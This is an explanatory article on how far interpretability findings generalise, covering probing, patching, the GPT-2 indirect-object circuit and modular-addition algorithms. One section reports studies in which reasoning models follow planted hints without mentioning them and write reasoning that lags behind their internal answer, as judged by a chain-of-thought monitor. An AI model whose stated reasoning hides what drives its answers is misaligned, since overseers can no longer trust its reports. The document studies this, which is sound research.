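# The scope of interpretability results: what a finding inside one AI model does and does not show

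## What a white-box finding is and four ways its scope is limited

A large language model is a neural network, which is a very long calculation with constants called weights. A training process adjusts the weights until the calculation predicts text well. Developers design this process but not the resulting calculation, and they mostly cannot explain how it arrives at a given answer. Interpretability is the field that tries to explain it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines mechanistic interpretability as the branch that examines a model's internal computations in relation to its behaviour.

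A white-box finding is a result that researchers get by measuring or changing a model's internals. A black-box, or behavioural, finding comes from inputs and outputs alone, such as the number of exam questions a model answers correctly out of five thousand. Behavioural tests are fast and inexpensive, but they cannot distinguish between two models that give the same answers for different reasons. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) mentions image models that identified fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. Such a model would score very well on photographs of fishermen holding their fish.

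Researchers who look inside the network can sometimes catch that sort of thing. Readers may also take their results to show what the model is really thinking. Whether a finding supports that stronger claim depends on exactly what the researchers measured.

### From text to activations and back

Most of the language models that interpretability researchers study are transformers, the design behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer first cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and swaps each token for a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and a block called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which transforms the list at each position separately. Both kinds of part add their result to the list that came in, so that, leaving out a rescaling step,

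$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_\ell$ is the list after layer $\ell$ and $h'_\ell$ is the list once the attention heads have made their addition. After the last layer the model turns the final position's list into a score for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token, appends it to the text and begins again.

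The numbers a layer produces are its activations. These are computed anew for each prompt, while the weights stay the same. Every part adds to a running total, so a researcher can ask how much one head contributed.

The parts that engineers built into a model are poor units of explanation because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and Sharkey and colleagues report the same of attention heads. Many researchers therefore work with features, meaning directions in the activations that seem to correspond to a concept. They often extract features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few learned features. A circuit is a subset of components or features, with the connections between them, that researchers think carries out some behaviour.

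### Probing, ablation, patching, steering

Probing examines a model without changing it. A researcher runs labelled texts through the model, records the activations at some layer, and trains a small classifier to predict the labels from them. If the classifier does well on new texts, the information can be extracted from the activations, but the model may not use it. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a paper on causal claims in interpretability, recounts an example. Probes on BERT, an early transformer, identified parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) with over 97% accuracy. Yet comparable probes also scored well on labels that researchers had assigned at random, and when Elazar and colleagues removed the information that the part-of-speech probes relied on, BERT predicted words almost as well as before.

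Elazar's group used a method related to ablation, in which researchers remove a component's contribution and see what stops working. They can remove the contribution by setting it to zero, to its average value, or to its value on some other input. These are different experiments and may give different results.

Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another, rather than removing them. Suppose a model continues "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". A researcher runs it on "The Colosseum is in", saves the activations at layer 5, pastes them into the Eiffel Tower run and lets the later layers run as usual. If the answer moves toward "Rome", information that distinguishes the two landmarks passes through the patched activations.

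In steering, the researcher adds a chosen vector to the activations, at some strength, while the model generates text. If the replies get more polite as the strength goes up, the vector can be used to control politeness. But the vector may mix several concepts, it may be one of many that would have worked, or adding it may change the activations in a way unlike anything in the network's ordinary processing. Joshi and colleagues raise all three possibilities as objections to the habit of concluding from a steering result that the model "represents" the concept.

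### Output, chain of thought and activations

Many current models write out reasoning before they answer. An observer can then study the output (the final answer), the chain of thought (the text leading up to it) and the activations computed while the model generates both, and can easily mistake evidence about one for evidence about another.

A model's chain of thought is generated text that reads like a transcript of its reasoning, but experiments show that it can leave things out. In the tests that *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews, researchers planted a hint in the prompt, and models frequently answered in line with the hint without mentioning it. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes this as a shortcut from prompt to answer that bypasses the written reasoning. The reasoning tends to be faithful, however, on tasks where the model needs it to get the answer.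 Each written token also becomes input to the next step, so a chain of thought can contribute to the calculation even where it describes that calculation poorly.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared the three sources directly. They gave two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS, four-option questions from MMLU-Redux, a broad exam that relies heavily on recall, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science problems. They then tried to predict each model's final answer from only the first part of its reasoning, in three ways. A probe predicted the answer from the activations. A "forced answer" prompt cut the reasoning short and made the model choose an option. A second language model, the monitor, read the reasoning so far and judged whether it had settled on an option.

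On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answer were right far earlier than the monitor. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 was asked what people meant by "New World Order". It wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times, while the probe gave one option a probability above 90% at every step. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved at similar rates.

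Boppana and colleagues call the MMLU pattern performative and speak of the model's internal belief. What they measured is a little narrower: a classifier can tell early on which letter the model will end with, and a model interrupted early mostly gives that letter. This is good evidence that the text lags behind the activations. It does not show that the remaining text was idle in every case. On a question about Python the probe had climbed to 90% for the answer that fits version 2 of the language; at step 38 the written reasoning turned to version 3, and text and probe changed together. (A well-calibrated probe should be wrong about one time in ten at that level, so nothing had malfunctioned.)

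### Four limits

The scope of a white-box finding is the set of models, methods, behaviours and domains for which someone has shown that it holds. The same experiment illustrates all four limits.

*Model.* In the full DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights, the probe predicted MMLU answers accurately almost from the start. In a related model with 1.5 billion weights, its accuracy began near chance and rose sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. The two models differ in more than size, because the smaller one is a Qwen network trained to imitate R1. Even two models of the same design can differ, because training starts from random numbers set by a seed, and a different seed gives different weights. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) argues that the field has no coherent theory of which parts of a claim about one trained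 model should carry over to another.

A finding's scope also depends on the method used. On this task, ordinary linear probes, which use one token's activations at a time, did little better than guessing, but probes that pool activations across all tokens up to that point succeeded. A team with only ordinary linear probes might have reported that the answer was absent.

Interventions can also give an incomplete picture of what causes an output. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) describes the problem of overdetermination. If two components are each sufficient for an effect, ablating only one changes nothing, so a researcher who tests them one at a time will conclude that neither is a cause. Patching can show that changing a component is enough to shift the output, but not whether other changes would have done the same. The choice of metric, or of the learned dictionary in a sparse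 autoencoder, can affect the conclusions just as much.

*Behaviour.* The probes learned to predict one of four letters. Boppana and colleagues did not test whether a model settles on the wording of an essay equally early.

*Domain.* Performativity was measured as the gap between the rate at which the probe's accuracy rises over the course of the reasoning and the same rate for the monitor. A gap near zero means that the text reveals the answer about as fast as the probe detects it. With the same weights and method, DeepSeek-R1's gap was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, so the claim that its reasoning is performative is true on the first exam and close to false on the second. For GPT-OSS the gaps were 0.435 and 0.227, a much milder contrast, so the domain limit also varies with the model. The probes were trained on MMLU questions and still gave well-calibrated predictions on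 GPQA-Diamond, which shows that a probe can carry over to a new domain even when the finding made with it does not.

### Association, intervention, counterfactual

A finding's scope is where it holds. Joshi and colleagues also ask what kind of claim a finding supports. They use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder, which has three rungs: association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on the next. Their running example is refusal, when a model declines to comply with a request.

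| Evidence | Question | What a positive result licenses | What it does not license |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations go together with refusing? | Refusal is decodable from this layer | This layer represents or computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | Changes here affect refusal under the conditions tested | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or the effect will hold for new kinds of prompt |
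| Counterfactual | On one particular prompt, where the model complied, would a different activation have led it to refuse? | In this run, the change would have produced a refusal | The same holds for other prompts |

The associational claim is that $p(y \mid h) \neq p(y)$, where $y$ is whether the model refuses and $h$ is the activations at a layer. In other words, knowing the activations helps to predict refusal. This could be because the layer causes refusal, or because an earlier layer encodes something else, such as the topic of the request, that affects both. An interventional claim concerns $p(y \mid do(h := \tilde{h}))$, where "do" means that the experimenter set the value. The topic can then no longer affect the activations, because their value doesn't depend on anything earlier in the network. Ablation, patching and steering all provide interventional evidence, usually averaged over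 a set of prompts.

An average effect, such as an intervention raising refusals from 40 in a hundred to 60, does not show what the intervention would have done in one particular conversation. Language models add a further difficulty because they generate text partly by chance. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) model each token choice by adding random noise to every token's score and selecting the token with the highest total. To estimate how a given sentence would have come out of an altered model, they infer noise consistent with the original sentence and reuse it in the altered model. The answer depends on how they model the noise. Two systems can give the same results under every possible intervention and still differ in what would have happened in a particular run, so more intervention experiments cannot decide between them.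 Ravfogel and colleagues justify their choice of noise largely by precedent and acknowledge that there are other options. When they applied the method to altered versions of GPT2-XL and LLaMA3-8b, edits aimed at one property had side effects. Interventions on gender, for instance, changed completions that had nothing to do with gender.

Researchers can rerun a neural network on the same prompt with the randomness switched off and one activation changed, which they can't do with a patient in a drug trial. This is some reason to think the second run shows the counterfactual, and Joshi and colleagues list as an open question when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide. Their reservation is that everything else may not stay fixed, because overwriting one activation also changes how the rest of the network processes what follows. Part of the observed effect may therefore come from how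 the researcher made the change.

Even if a researcher can read a property off the activations, show that changing it changes the behaviour, and defensibly argue that it made the difference on the prompt she cares about, she may have only one of several explanations that fit her data equally well, or a fragment of a larger process. Leibniz raised an older difficulty. He imagined a thinking machine enlarged until a visitor could walk around inside it, and held that the visitor would find parts pushing on one another and nothing that explained a perception. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) applies the image to language models, where the visitor would find activations, circuits and attention heads, but no sentence stating a reason. This leaves open what a researcher would have to show before she could call a finding the model's actual reasoning.

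## The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

A language model that reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to explain from start to finish how GPT-2 small does this. OpenAI released GPT-2 small in 2019, and it has 12 layers with 12 attention heads in each. The task is called indirect object identification in the paper, because Mary is the indirect object of "gave". A simple rule for solving it is to list the names so far, cross out the one that occurs twice, and output the other. Wang and colleagues claimed that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads carry out roughly this rule.

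Other researchers have re-tested the claim many times. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, called the circuit the most studied in the literature on language models. It is therefore a good case for seeing what happens to a careful white-box finding when other people change the method, the prompts and the task.

### The task and the score

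Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates, which they filled with names from a list of 100 English first names and with places and objects from a short list of common words. Each template also had a second version with the first two names in the opposite order. In every sentence, one person gives or says something to another.

They scored the model by its logit difference, which is the right name's logit (its score before conversion to a probability) minus the wrong name's. Over 100,000 sentences GPT-2 small had an average of 3.56, which corresponds to making "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". It preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. (It gave the right name a probability of only 49% on average, since plenty of other words could come next.)

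To remove a head, the researchers replaced its output with its average output on a second set of sentences, built from the same templates but with three unrelated names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". No name repeats in these sentences, so the average contains no information about which name to rule out. It still contains information common to both sets, including that a name should come next.

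Wang and colleagues found the heads by working backwards from the output. Using a technique they call path patching, they replaced one head's output with the output it would have had on a three-name sentence. They let the change reach only a chosen destination and kept all the other heads at their original values. When the destination was the final scores, only a few heads in the last layers had much effect. They then made those heads the destination, looked for the heads that affected them, and repeated this step back to the early layers.

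| Class | Heads | Role in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first "John" and pass on where it was |
| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Induction | 4 | At the second "John", attend to the word after the first one, which is another way of detecting the repeat |
| S-inhibition | 4 | At the last word, pick up this information and turn the name movers away from "John" |
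| Name mover | 3 | At the last word, attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Attend to the same name and lower its score |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over the copying if the name movers are gone |

The evidence for some of these roles is good. Wang and colleagues tested whether name movers copy names by calculating what each head would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

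They also asked what the S-inhibition heads transmit, and found two signals: where the repeated name first appeared, and which name it is. They patched in outputs of these four heads from sentences in which one or both signals pointed the wrong way. With the position signal reversed, the average logit difference went from 3.55 to −0.99. With both reversed it was −3.16, so the model preferred "John" nearly as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". A simple sum fits all six combinations that they tried fairly well:

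$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$$

where each $S$ is 1 for the original signal and −1 for the reversed one, and $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 0 if the name is random. This is a long way from observing that some heads light up on names. It is an account of what passes between two groups of heads, and it predicts how far the answer will move.

### What the 87% leaves out

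For the circuit as a whole, Wang and colleagues averaged out every head that did not belong to it and measured the logit difference again. It fell short of the full model's 3.56 by 0.46, so the circuit recovered

$$\frac{3.56 - 0.46}{3.56} = \frac{3.10}{3.56} \approx 87\%$$

of the model's performance. This is the faithfulness score that people usually quote.

The calculation covers only attention heads, and all the MLPs kept running. Removing any single MLP except the first did little harm, but when Wang and colleagues removed every MLP after the first, the logit difference dropped to −1.1 and the model favoured the wrong name. The 26 heads therefore rely on MLPs whose contribution nobody had explained. Wang and colleagues left that question to later work.

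An incomplete circuit can also score well. Wang and colleagues built a cruder 13-head version of their circuit, with no backup or negative heads and only some of the duplicate-token and induction heads. Its logit difference was 0.1 away from the full model's, closer than the proposed circuit's, which was 0.46 away.

They therefore added a harder test, completeness. They removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, then compared the two. If the circuit contains everything that the model uses, performance should drop equally in both. The circuit did well when they removed heads at random or a whole class at a time. But when they searched for the sets of heads that would most widen the gap between circuit and model, they found sets for which it reached 3.09, most of the original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation.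 The circuit thus failed the strictest test in the 2022 paper, a result that people tend to leave out when they cite the paper.

### Self-repair

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by accident. They removed all three name movers at once, expecting the model to fail, but the logit difference dropped by only 5%. Other heads had started to supply the name. The negative name movers had also become less negative, and one of the two now raised the score it normally lowers.

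This is usually called self-repair. It differs from overdetermination in that most of the backup heads contribute little until the name movers are removed. An ablation study therefore measures the model after it has compensated, and a researcher who relied on one here would have concluded that the name movers account for a twentieth of the behaviour. Path patching gave a better answer because it holds the other heads fixed, so they can't compensate.

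McGrath and colleagues found that dormant backup behaviour can hide a component's importance in large language models too, according to Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*

It is unclear why a model would have backup heads. Wang and colleagues suggest that the reason is dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network and so favors networks that still work without them, but they did not test this. The eight backup heads also differ in behavior. Four act much like name movers, two copy both names equally, one favors "John", and one seems to track the subjects of clauses. Wang and colleagues counted a head as a backup if it was outside the other classes and its effect after the removal exceeded 2%. They describe this cut-off as arbitrary, and the circuit's total of 26 heads depends on it.

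### Changing how the circuit is tested

Miller and colleagues kept the circuit fixed and varied the test. Wang and colleagues had tested it by replacing the outputs of whole attention heads with averages, separately at each position in the sentence. Each of these choices had reasonable alternatives.

| Change to the test | Effect on the share of the logit difference recovered |
|---|---|
| Cut individual connections between components, not whole heads | Substantially higher |
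| Fill in activations from another prompt in place of an average | Lower, though not significantly so when cutting connections |
| Ablate at every position in the sentence | Lower |
| Compute the average over more three-name sentences | Higher |
| Use only sentences in which the repeated name comes first | Higher than with the other order |
| Take the percentage for each prompt and then average | Substantially higher |

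The test in the first row most closely matches what Wang and colleagues claimed in 2022. They described their circuit as a set of connections, and this test keeps those connections, at the positions they specified, and cuts all others. The median score was well over 100%, which complicates the 2022 result. The circuit alone preferred the right name more strongly than the whole model did, so the parts left out were, on balance, weakening that preference.

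The choice in the last row, whether to average before or after taking percentages, can change the score substantially, as a made-up example shows. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 6 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 4.5 and 1.5. Averaging first, as Wang and colleagues did, gives 3.0 out of 3.5, or 86%. Taking percentages first gives 75% and 150%, which average to about 113% for the same circuit. The example also shows that an average near 87% can come from prompts on which the circuit does much worse and much better than the model. Miller and colleagues found this kind of spread. The middle half of prompts covered a range of up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers scored in the tens of thousands of percent, presumably because the full model hardly preferred either name and the calculation divided by a number close to zero.

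A different circuit gives the starkest numbers. Pythia 2.8B, an open model, can name the sport that a famous athlete plays, and Miller and colleagues tested a circuit for this with three possible answers. If they ablated the entire model with averages, it was right about 33% of the time, as one would expect from guessing. If they filled in activations from a prompt about another athlete, it was right 0% of the time, since the other athlete always played a different sport and the model named that one. The circuit itself also scored 0% under this second method, and far better under the first. (The researchers who proposed it had only wanted to locate where the model recalls the fact, so this does not refute them.)

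Miller and colleagues argue that in many cases there is no single correct ablation, because the choice of ablation helps define the task. Their example is a toy transformer whose weights were compiled from a written program, so its workings are known exactly. For each letter in a string, it outputs the fraction of letters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only the position of each letter. Setting that connection to zero breaks the model, so by this test it belongs to the circuit. It doesn't belong if the test is to swap in its value from another string, which changes nothing because positions are the same in every string. Whether the connection is part of the circuit depends on whether tracking position counts as part of the task.

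The same applies to the Mary and John example, because averages over three-name sentences preserve the information that a name comes next. The 87% therefore measures how much of GPT-2 small's preference for the correct name these heads recover, given that the model is about to produce a name. Following Miller and colleagues' advice, a researcher who also wanted to find the mechanism that makes the model produce a name at all would use zeros instead of averages, and would probably find a different circuit.

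### Patching a single direction

All of these tests replace the output of a whole component or connection. Researchers often want to be more precise and say that a particular direction in the activations encodes, for instance, which of the two names came first. The natural test is to patch only that direction. If $v$ is a direction of length one, and $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the amounts of it present in the activations on prompts A and B, the patched activation is

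$$\mathrm{act}_B + (p_A - p_B)\,v$$

Makelov and colleagues showed that even if the model then behaves on B as it would on A in the relevant respect, it may not use $v$ to keep track of the matter.

A network with three hidden units shows why. For an input $x$, the units take the values $x$, 0 and $x$. The output is 0 times the first, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third, so the network returns $x$. Only the third unit carries the input to the output. The first varies with the input but is not connected to the output, and the second is connected but always 0.

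We can now run the network on 1 and patch in a value from a run on 5, along the direction that mixes the first two units equally. The two runs differ by 4 in the first unit, and the patch divides this difference between the first and second units, adding 2 to each. The units become 3, 2 and 1, and the output is $0 \times 3 + 2 \times 2 + 1 \times 1 = 5$, the same as in the run on 5. But the patch did not change the third unit, which the network relies on. It changed the output through the second unit, which is 0 on every real input.

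Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. In GPT-2 small, they found a direction inside an MLP that appears, when patched, to encode the positions of the two names, even though that MLP contributes almost nothing to the circuit according to Wang and colleagues' analysis. They expect such directions to be common in MLPs that lie between two communicating components. They do not reject the method. They also found a direction for the same information in the running total that the layers add to, and further experiments supported the claim that the model uses that direction.

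Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed the criticised search method, objected in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. Part of their objection concerns the test Makelov and colleagues use to recognise an illusion. The test splits a direction into a part that can affect the next step and a part that cannot, then patches only the first part. If most of the effect disappears, the direction is suspect. Wu and colleagues applied this test to the third unit of the toy network, which plainly produces the output. Patching the whole direction gives 5, but patching only the first part gives 1.8, so the test wrongly marks this unit as suspect.

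That figure depends on scaling. Wu and colleagues note that the original code rescales the effective part to length one, and say that this would make matters worse. With this rescaling, the result is 5 again, so the third unit passes the test. But the misleading direction also passes, because only one direction affects the output in this tiny network. With or without the rescaling, the toy example gives no reason to trust the test, which is most of what the reply needed to show.

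Wu and colleagues also object to the evidence from GPT-2 small. They prefer to count how often a patch changes the model's answer to the one the patch should produce. Patching the directions in MLPs did this on between 0.0% and 4.2% of prompts, in a model that gets 91.6% right without patching, and they interpret such figures as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had measured how much of the logit difference the patch removed on average, which can be considerable even if the answer rarely changes.

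Wu and colleagues also object to the word "illusion". They argue that directions like these are facts about a network's geometry and that a good method ought to discover them. That seems fair, but a patch along one direction can still produce the expected output through a pathway the model does not normally use, and we can't detect this from the output alone.

### Other prompts

If the model follows the rule proposed by Wang and colleagues and excludes the repeated name, then repeating both names should cause errors. They tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John hands over the milk. The average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the wrong name received the higher logit 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% before. Inserting a sentence that mentioned John instead had no such effect, so the extra words alone did not cause the errors.

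This prediction from the circuit was correct, but the circuit does not fully explain how the model handled the altered prompts. On those prompts, the S-inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", a pattern that did not arise in the original analysis. A model that followed only the rule would have had no way to choose between two repeated names, yet GPT-2 small still favoured the right one on about three prompts in four.

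Other evidence suggests that the circuit is not uniform across prompts. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) cites work by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, who found that the circuit can fail systematically on certain harmless-looking inputs. It also cites Franco and colleagues, who traced a separate circuit for each prompt and found that these circuits fall into families.

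Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the task fixed and changed only the statistics of the input. In their task, which was simpler than Wang's, the input contains a sequence such as A B C D and later repeats A B C, and the model must produce D. They sorted the vocabulary of the Pythia models into four bands, from rare tokens to common ones, and added a mixed control condition. They then ran ACDC, an algorithm that deletes connections whose removal makes little difference to the output. Five models from 70 million to 1.4 billion weights, five conditions and three runs of each gave them 75 circuits.

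The circuits differed from band to band, and those for rare tokens were larger. But connections that appeared in only one band's circuit also improved performance on the other bands, and a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated runs within one band also produced different circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the algorithm draws from a pool of interchangeable circuits. They use the term "phantom specialization" for the apparent division between mechanisms for rare and common words.

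They did not test the indirect-object task, but their result matters to readers who may take the 2022 list of heads for the only circuit that performs it. (Whether such evidence can ever single out one explanation is easier to study in simpler networks.) Like Miller and colleagues, they also found that a circuit's score depends on how it is tested, but the difference went in the opposite direction. Keeping every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, not just the selected ones, raised its accuracy by up to 0.85, apparently on a scale from 0 to 1. For Mary and John, the stricter test on connections had given the higher score, though with a different measure. A reader therefore can't correct a published score by subtracting a standard amount.

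### Other tasks

A circuit that is faithful and turns up reliably may still not be specific to the task, because the same components might be needed for everything else. Wang and colleagues found a hint of this when they tested sequences of random tokens repeated twice. Most of their name movers and backup heads also pushed towards the correct next token there.

Merullo and colleagues (2024) compared the indirect-object circuit with a circuit for another task, Colored Objects, in the larger GPT-2 Medium. Both tasks require the model to copy a word from earlier in the text. They found that the two circuits shared 78% of their attention heads, and concluded that models reuse components for tasks with a similar structure.

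Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, asked whether tasks without similar structure would share less. They used six tasks: indirect objects, two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, a multiple-choice task that involves copying a colour, and the easy and hard halves of ARC, a set of science questions. They tested seven models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and OLMo families, with 1 to 8 billion weights. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they ranked the model's heads and MLPs using a fast approximation to patching, and called the highest-ranked ones that example's circuit.

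They defined consistency as the extent to which the same components recur within a task. If $C_i$ is the circuit for example $i$, and $S$ is the set of components that appear in at least 97% of the examples' circuits, the measure is

$$\text{reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

With circuits of the top 10% of components, reuse was mostly between 40% and 70%. Removing the shared components usually hurt performance more than removing the same number of randomly chosen heads and MLPs. For addition, the difference in accuracy loss was 80–100% of the original accuracy. Li and Subramani also followed OLMo-2-1B through training, where reuse peaked early at around 50–60% and then fell, to 18–37% on the indirect-object task.

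To test whether each circuit was specific to its task, they removed one task's circuit and tested the model on another. In Llama-3.2-3B, removing the addition circuit reduced accuracy at addition by 99%, and removing other tasks' circuits reduced it by an average of 99%. For the harder ARC questions, the reductions were 41% and 40%. In this model and in the Qwen models, removing a task's own circuit did hardly more damage than removing another task's circuit. Circuits for different tasks typically overlapped by 0.46 to 0.89, compared with about 0.05 expected by chance.

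These numbers are weaker evidence against task-specific circuits than they seem. Accuracy can barely fall further once a model has lost 99% of it, so the addition comparison couldn't have shown that removing addition's own circuit does more damage. In a finer test, Li and Subramani removed only the components of the addition circuit that weren't also in the other task's circuit, and Llama-3.2-3B lost about 83 points on addition, compared with 18 on other tasks. The gap was much smaller for ARC and the colour task.

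They also removed components by setting them to zero. According to Miller and colleagues, this destroys general information, such as what kind of word comes next, along with information specific to the task. One would therefore expect some loss of specificity, and using average values instead of zeros might have given different results.

Li and Subramani attribute the overlap largely to MLPs, which are few and which every task seems to need. MLPs can't fully explain it, though. In the Llama and Qwen models, around 70% of the components in these circuits were attention heads. In the Gemma models over 90% were MLPs, yet these models showed the clearest differences between tasks. Removing the colour task's own circuit reduced one Gemma model's performance by 68%, compared with 42% for the other tasks' circuits. Li and Subramani suggest that studying units smaller than whole heads and MLPs might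 reveal more specific circuits, which is plausible but hasn't yet been shown.

None of this overturns the core of the 2022 account. In GPT-2 small, on sentences like those in the templates, some heads detect the repeated name, others use that information to turn attention away from it, and others copy the remaining name. The reversed signals and the doubled names support this, and neither result depends on the 87% score. The evidence counts against stronger interpretations. The model uses more than the 26 heads, the score is specific to one way of testing them, and at least some of them also work on text unrelated to indirect objects.

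## Modular addition: one task, several algorithms

GPT-2 small is too large, and English too varied, for anyone to check a proposed circuit on every possible input. Researchers avoid both problems by training small networks on arithmetic, most often addition modulo $p$, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by $p$. On a clock, where $p = 12$, a five-hour shift that starts at 9 ends at 2. The network receives two numbers $a$ and $b$ between 0 and $p-1$ and must output the answer $c$. With $p = 59$ there are only 3,481 possible inputs, so a researcher can test them all.

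### Numbers as angles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small transformers on this task and worked out the algorithm they had learned. The network places each number on a circle. For a whole number $k$, called the frequency, let $w = 2\pi k/p$. The number $a$ then becomes the point $(\cos wa, \sin wa)$, and adding $b$ means rotating this point by the angle $wb$. Two identities from school trigonometry give the result:

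$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb$$
$$\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa \cos wb + \cos wa \sin wb$$

On the paper's companion website, Nanda and colleagues describe the last step as rotating back by each candidate answer $c$, which gives $c$ a logit proportional to $\cos(w(a+b-c))$. For prime $p$, the cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only at the right answer. The network needs no separate step to compute the remainder, because a cosine repeats after a full turn.

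Take $p = 7$ and the sum $3 + 5$, whose answer is 1. The logits for two different frequencies, and their total, are:

| Candidate $c$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k = 1$ | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| $k = 2$ | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| Total | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |

Either frequency alone gets the answer right, but using both makes the margin over the best wrong answer much larger, because the highest-scoring wrong answers differ between the two frequencies. The second frequency matters more as $p$ grows. With $p = 59$ and one frequency, the best wrong answer scores 0.994, compared with 1 for the correct answer.

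Trained networks use several frequencies, and which ones they use depends on the seed. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) lists four networks trained on addition modulo 113. One used frequencies 16, 30 and 56, and another used 43, 49, 52 and 53. Only frequency 56 appeared in two of the four networks.

The account also helped explain grokking, in which these networks memorise their training examples early and only much later, quite abruptly, begin to answer new questions correctly. Once Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could measure how much of it was present at each stage of training. According to Barez and colleagues' summary of the result, the circuit had been growing the whole time that test accuracy was still flat.

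### Averaging instead of multiplying

The identities above multiply the coordinates of $a$ by those of $b$, and a transformer can do this multiplication with its attention heads. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called this algorithm the Clock. To see what happens without it, they trained a second transformer with its attention fixed at a constant value. Its attention layer could only add the two embeddings (the points for $a$ and $b$), but the transformer still learned the task.

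The average of two points on the circle is

$$\frac{E_a + E_b}{2} = \cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

The vector in brackets has length one, so the average has length $|\cos(w(a-b)/2)|$. Its direction depends on half the angle of the sum. Pairs with the same answer can therefore have averages on opposite sides of the centre, as $4+4$ and $0+1$ do modulo 7. The averages of all pairs with the same answer still lie on one line through the centre, so the network has to determine the answer from that line, regardless of which side the average is on.

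Absolute values do this, and ordinary MLP units compute them easily. Zhong and colleagues point out that $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is roughly $\cos 2t$, so a difference of two absolute values also doubles the angle back to that of the full sum. (It is only rough: at 22.5 degrees it gives 0.54, not 0.71.) The logits become

$$\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos(w(a+b-c))$$

Zhong and colleagues called this the Pizza algorithm, because the lines divide the disc into slices. It has the same second factor as the Clock, but the first depends on how far apart the two inputs are. For four sums that equal 1 modulo 7, with $k = 1$, the right answer's logit is:

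| Sum | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| $4+4$ | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| $0+1$ | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| $3+5$ | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| $2+6$ | 1.00 | 0.22 |

Numbers on opposite sides of the circle are the hardest case. On a 12-hour clock face, the average of 1 and 7 is the exact centre, and so is the average of 2 and 8, so the average doesn't distinguish a sum of 8 from a sum of 10. Using several frequencies helps here too, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues restricted the constant-attention network to one of its circles, its accuracy was 32.8% and dropped to zero at particular values of $a-b$. With three circles, its accuracy was 91.4%. The ordinary transformer scored 100% with the same number of components.

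### Which networks learn which

Zhong and colleagues mainly tested whether the right answer's logit depends on $a-b$, as the Pizza formula implies. They computed how much this logit varies among pairs with the same difference, as a share of its overall variation. A low share means that the difference largely determines the logit. The share was 0.17 for the constant-attention network and 0.85 for the ordinary one. They also compared how the logits respond to small changes in each input's embedding. The Pizza algorithm averages the two embeddings, so the responses should match, whereas in the Clock the response to $a$ depends on $b$. The similarity was 99% in the constant-attention network and 33% in the ordinary one.

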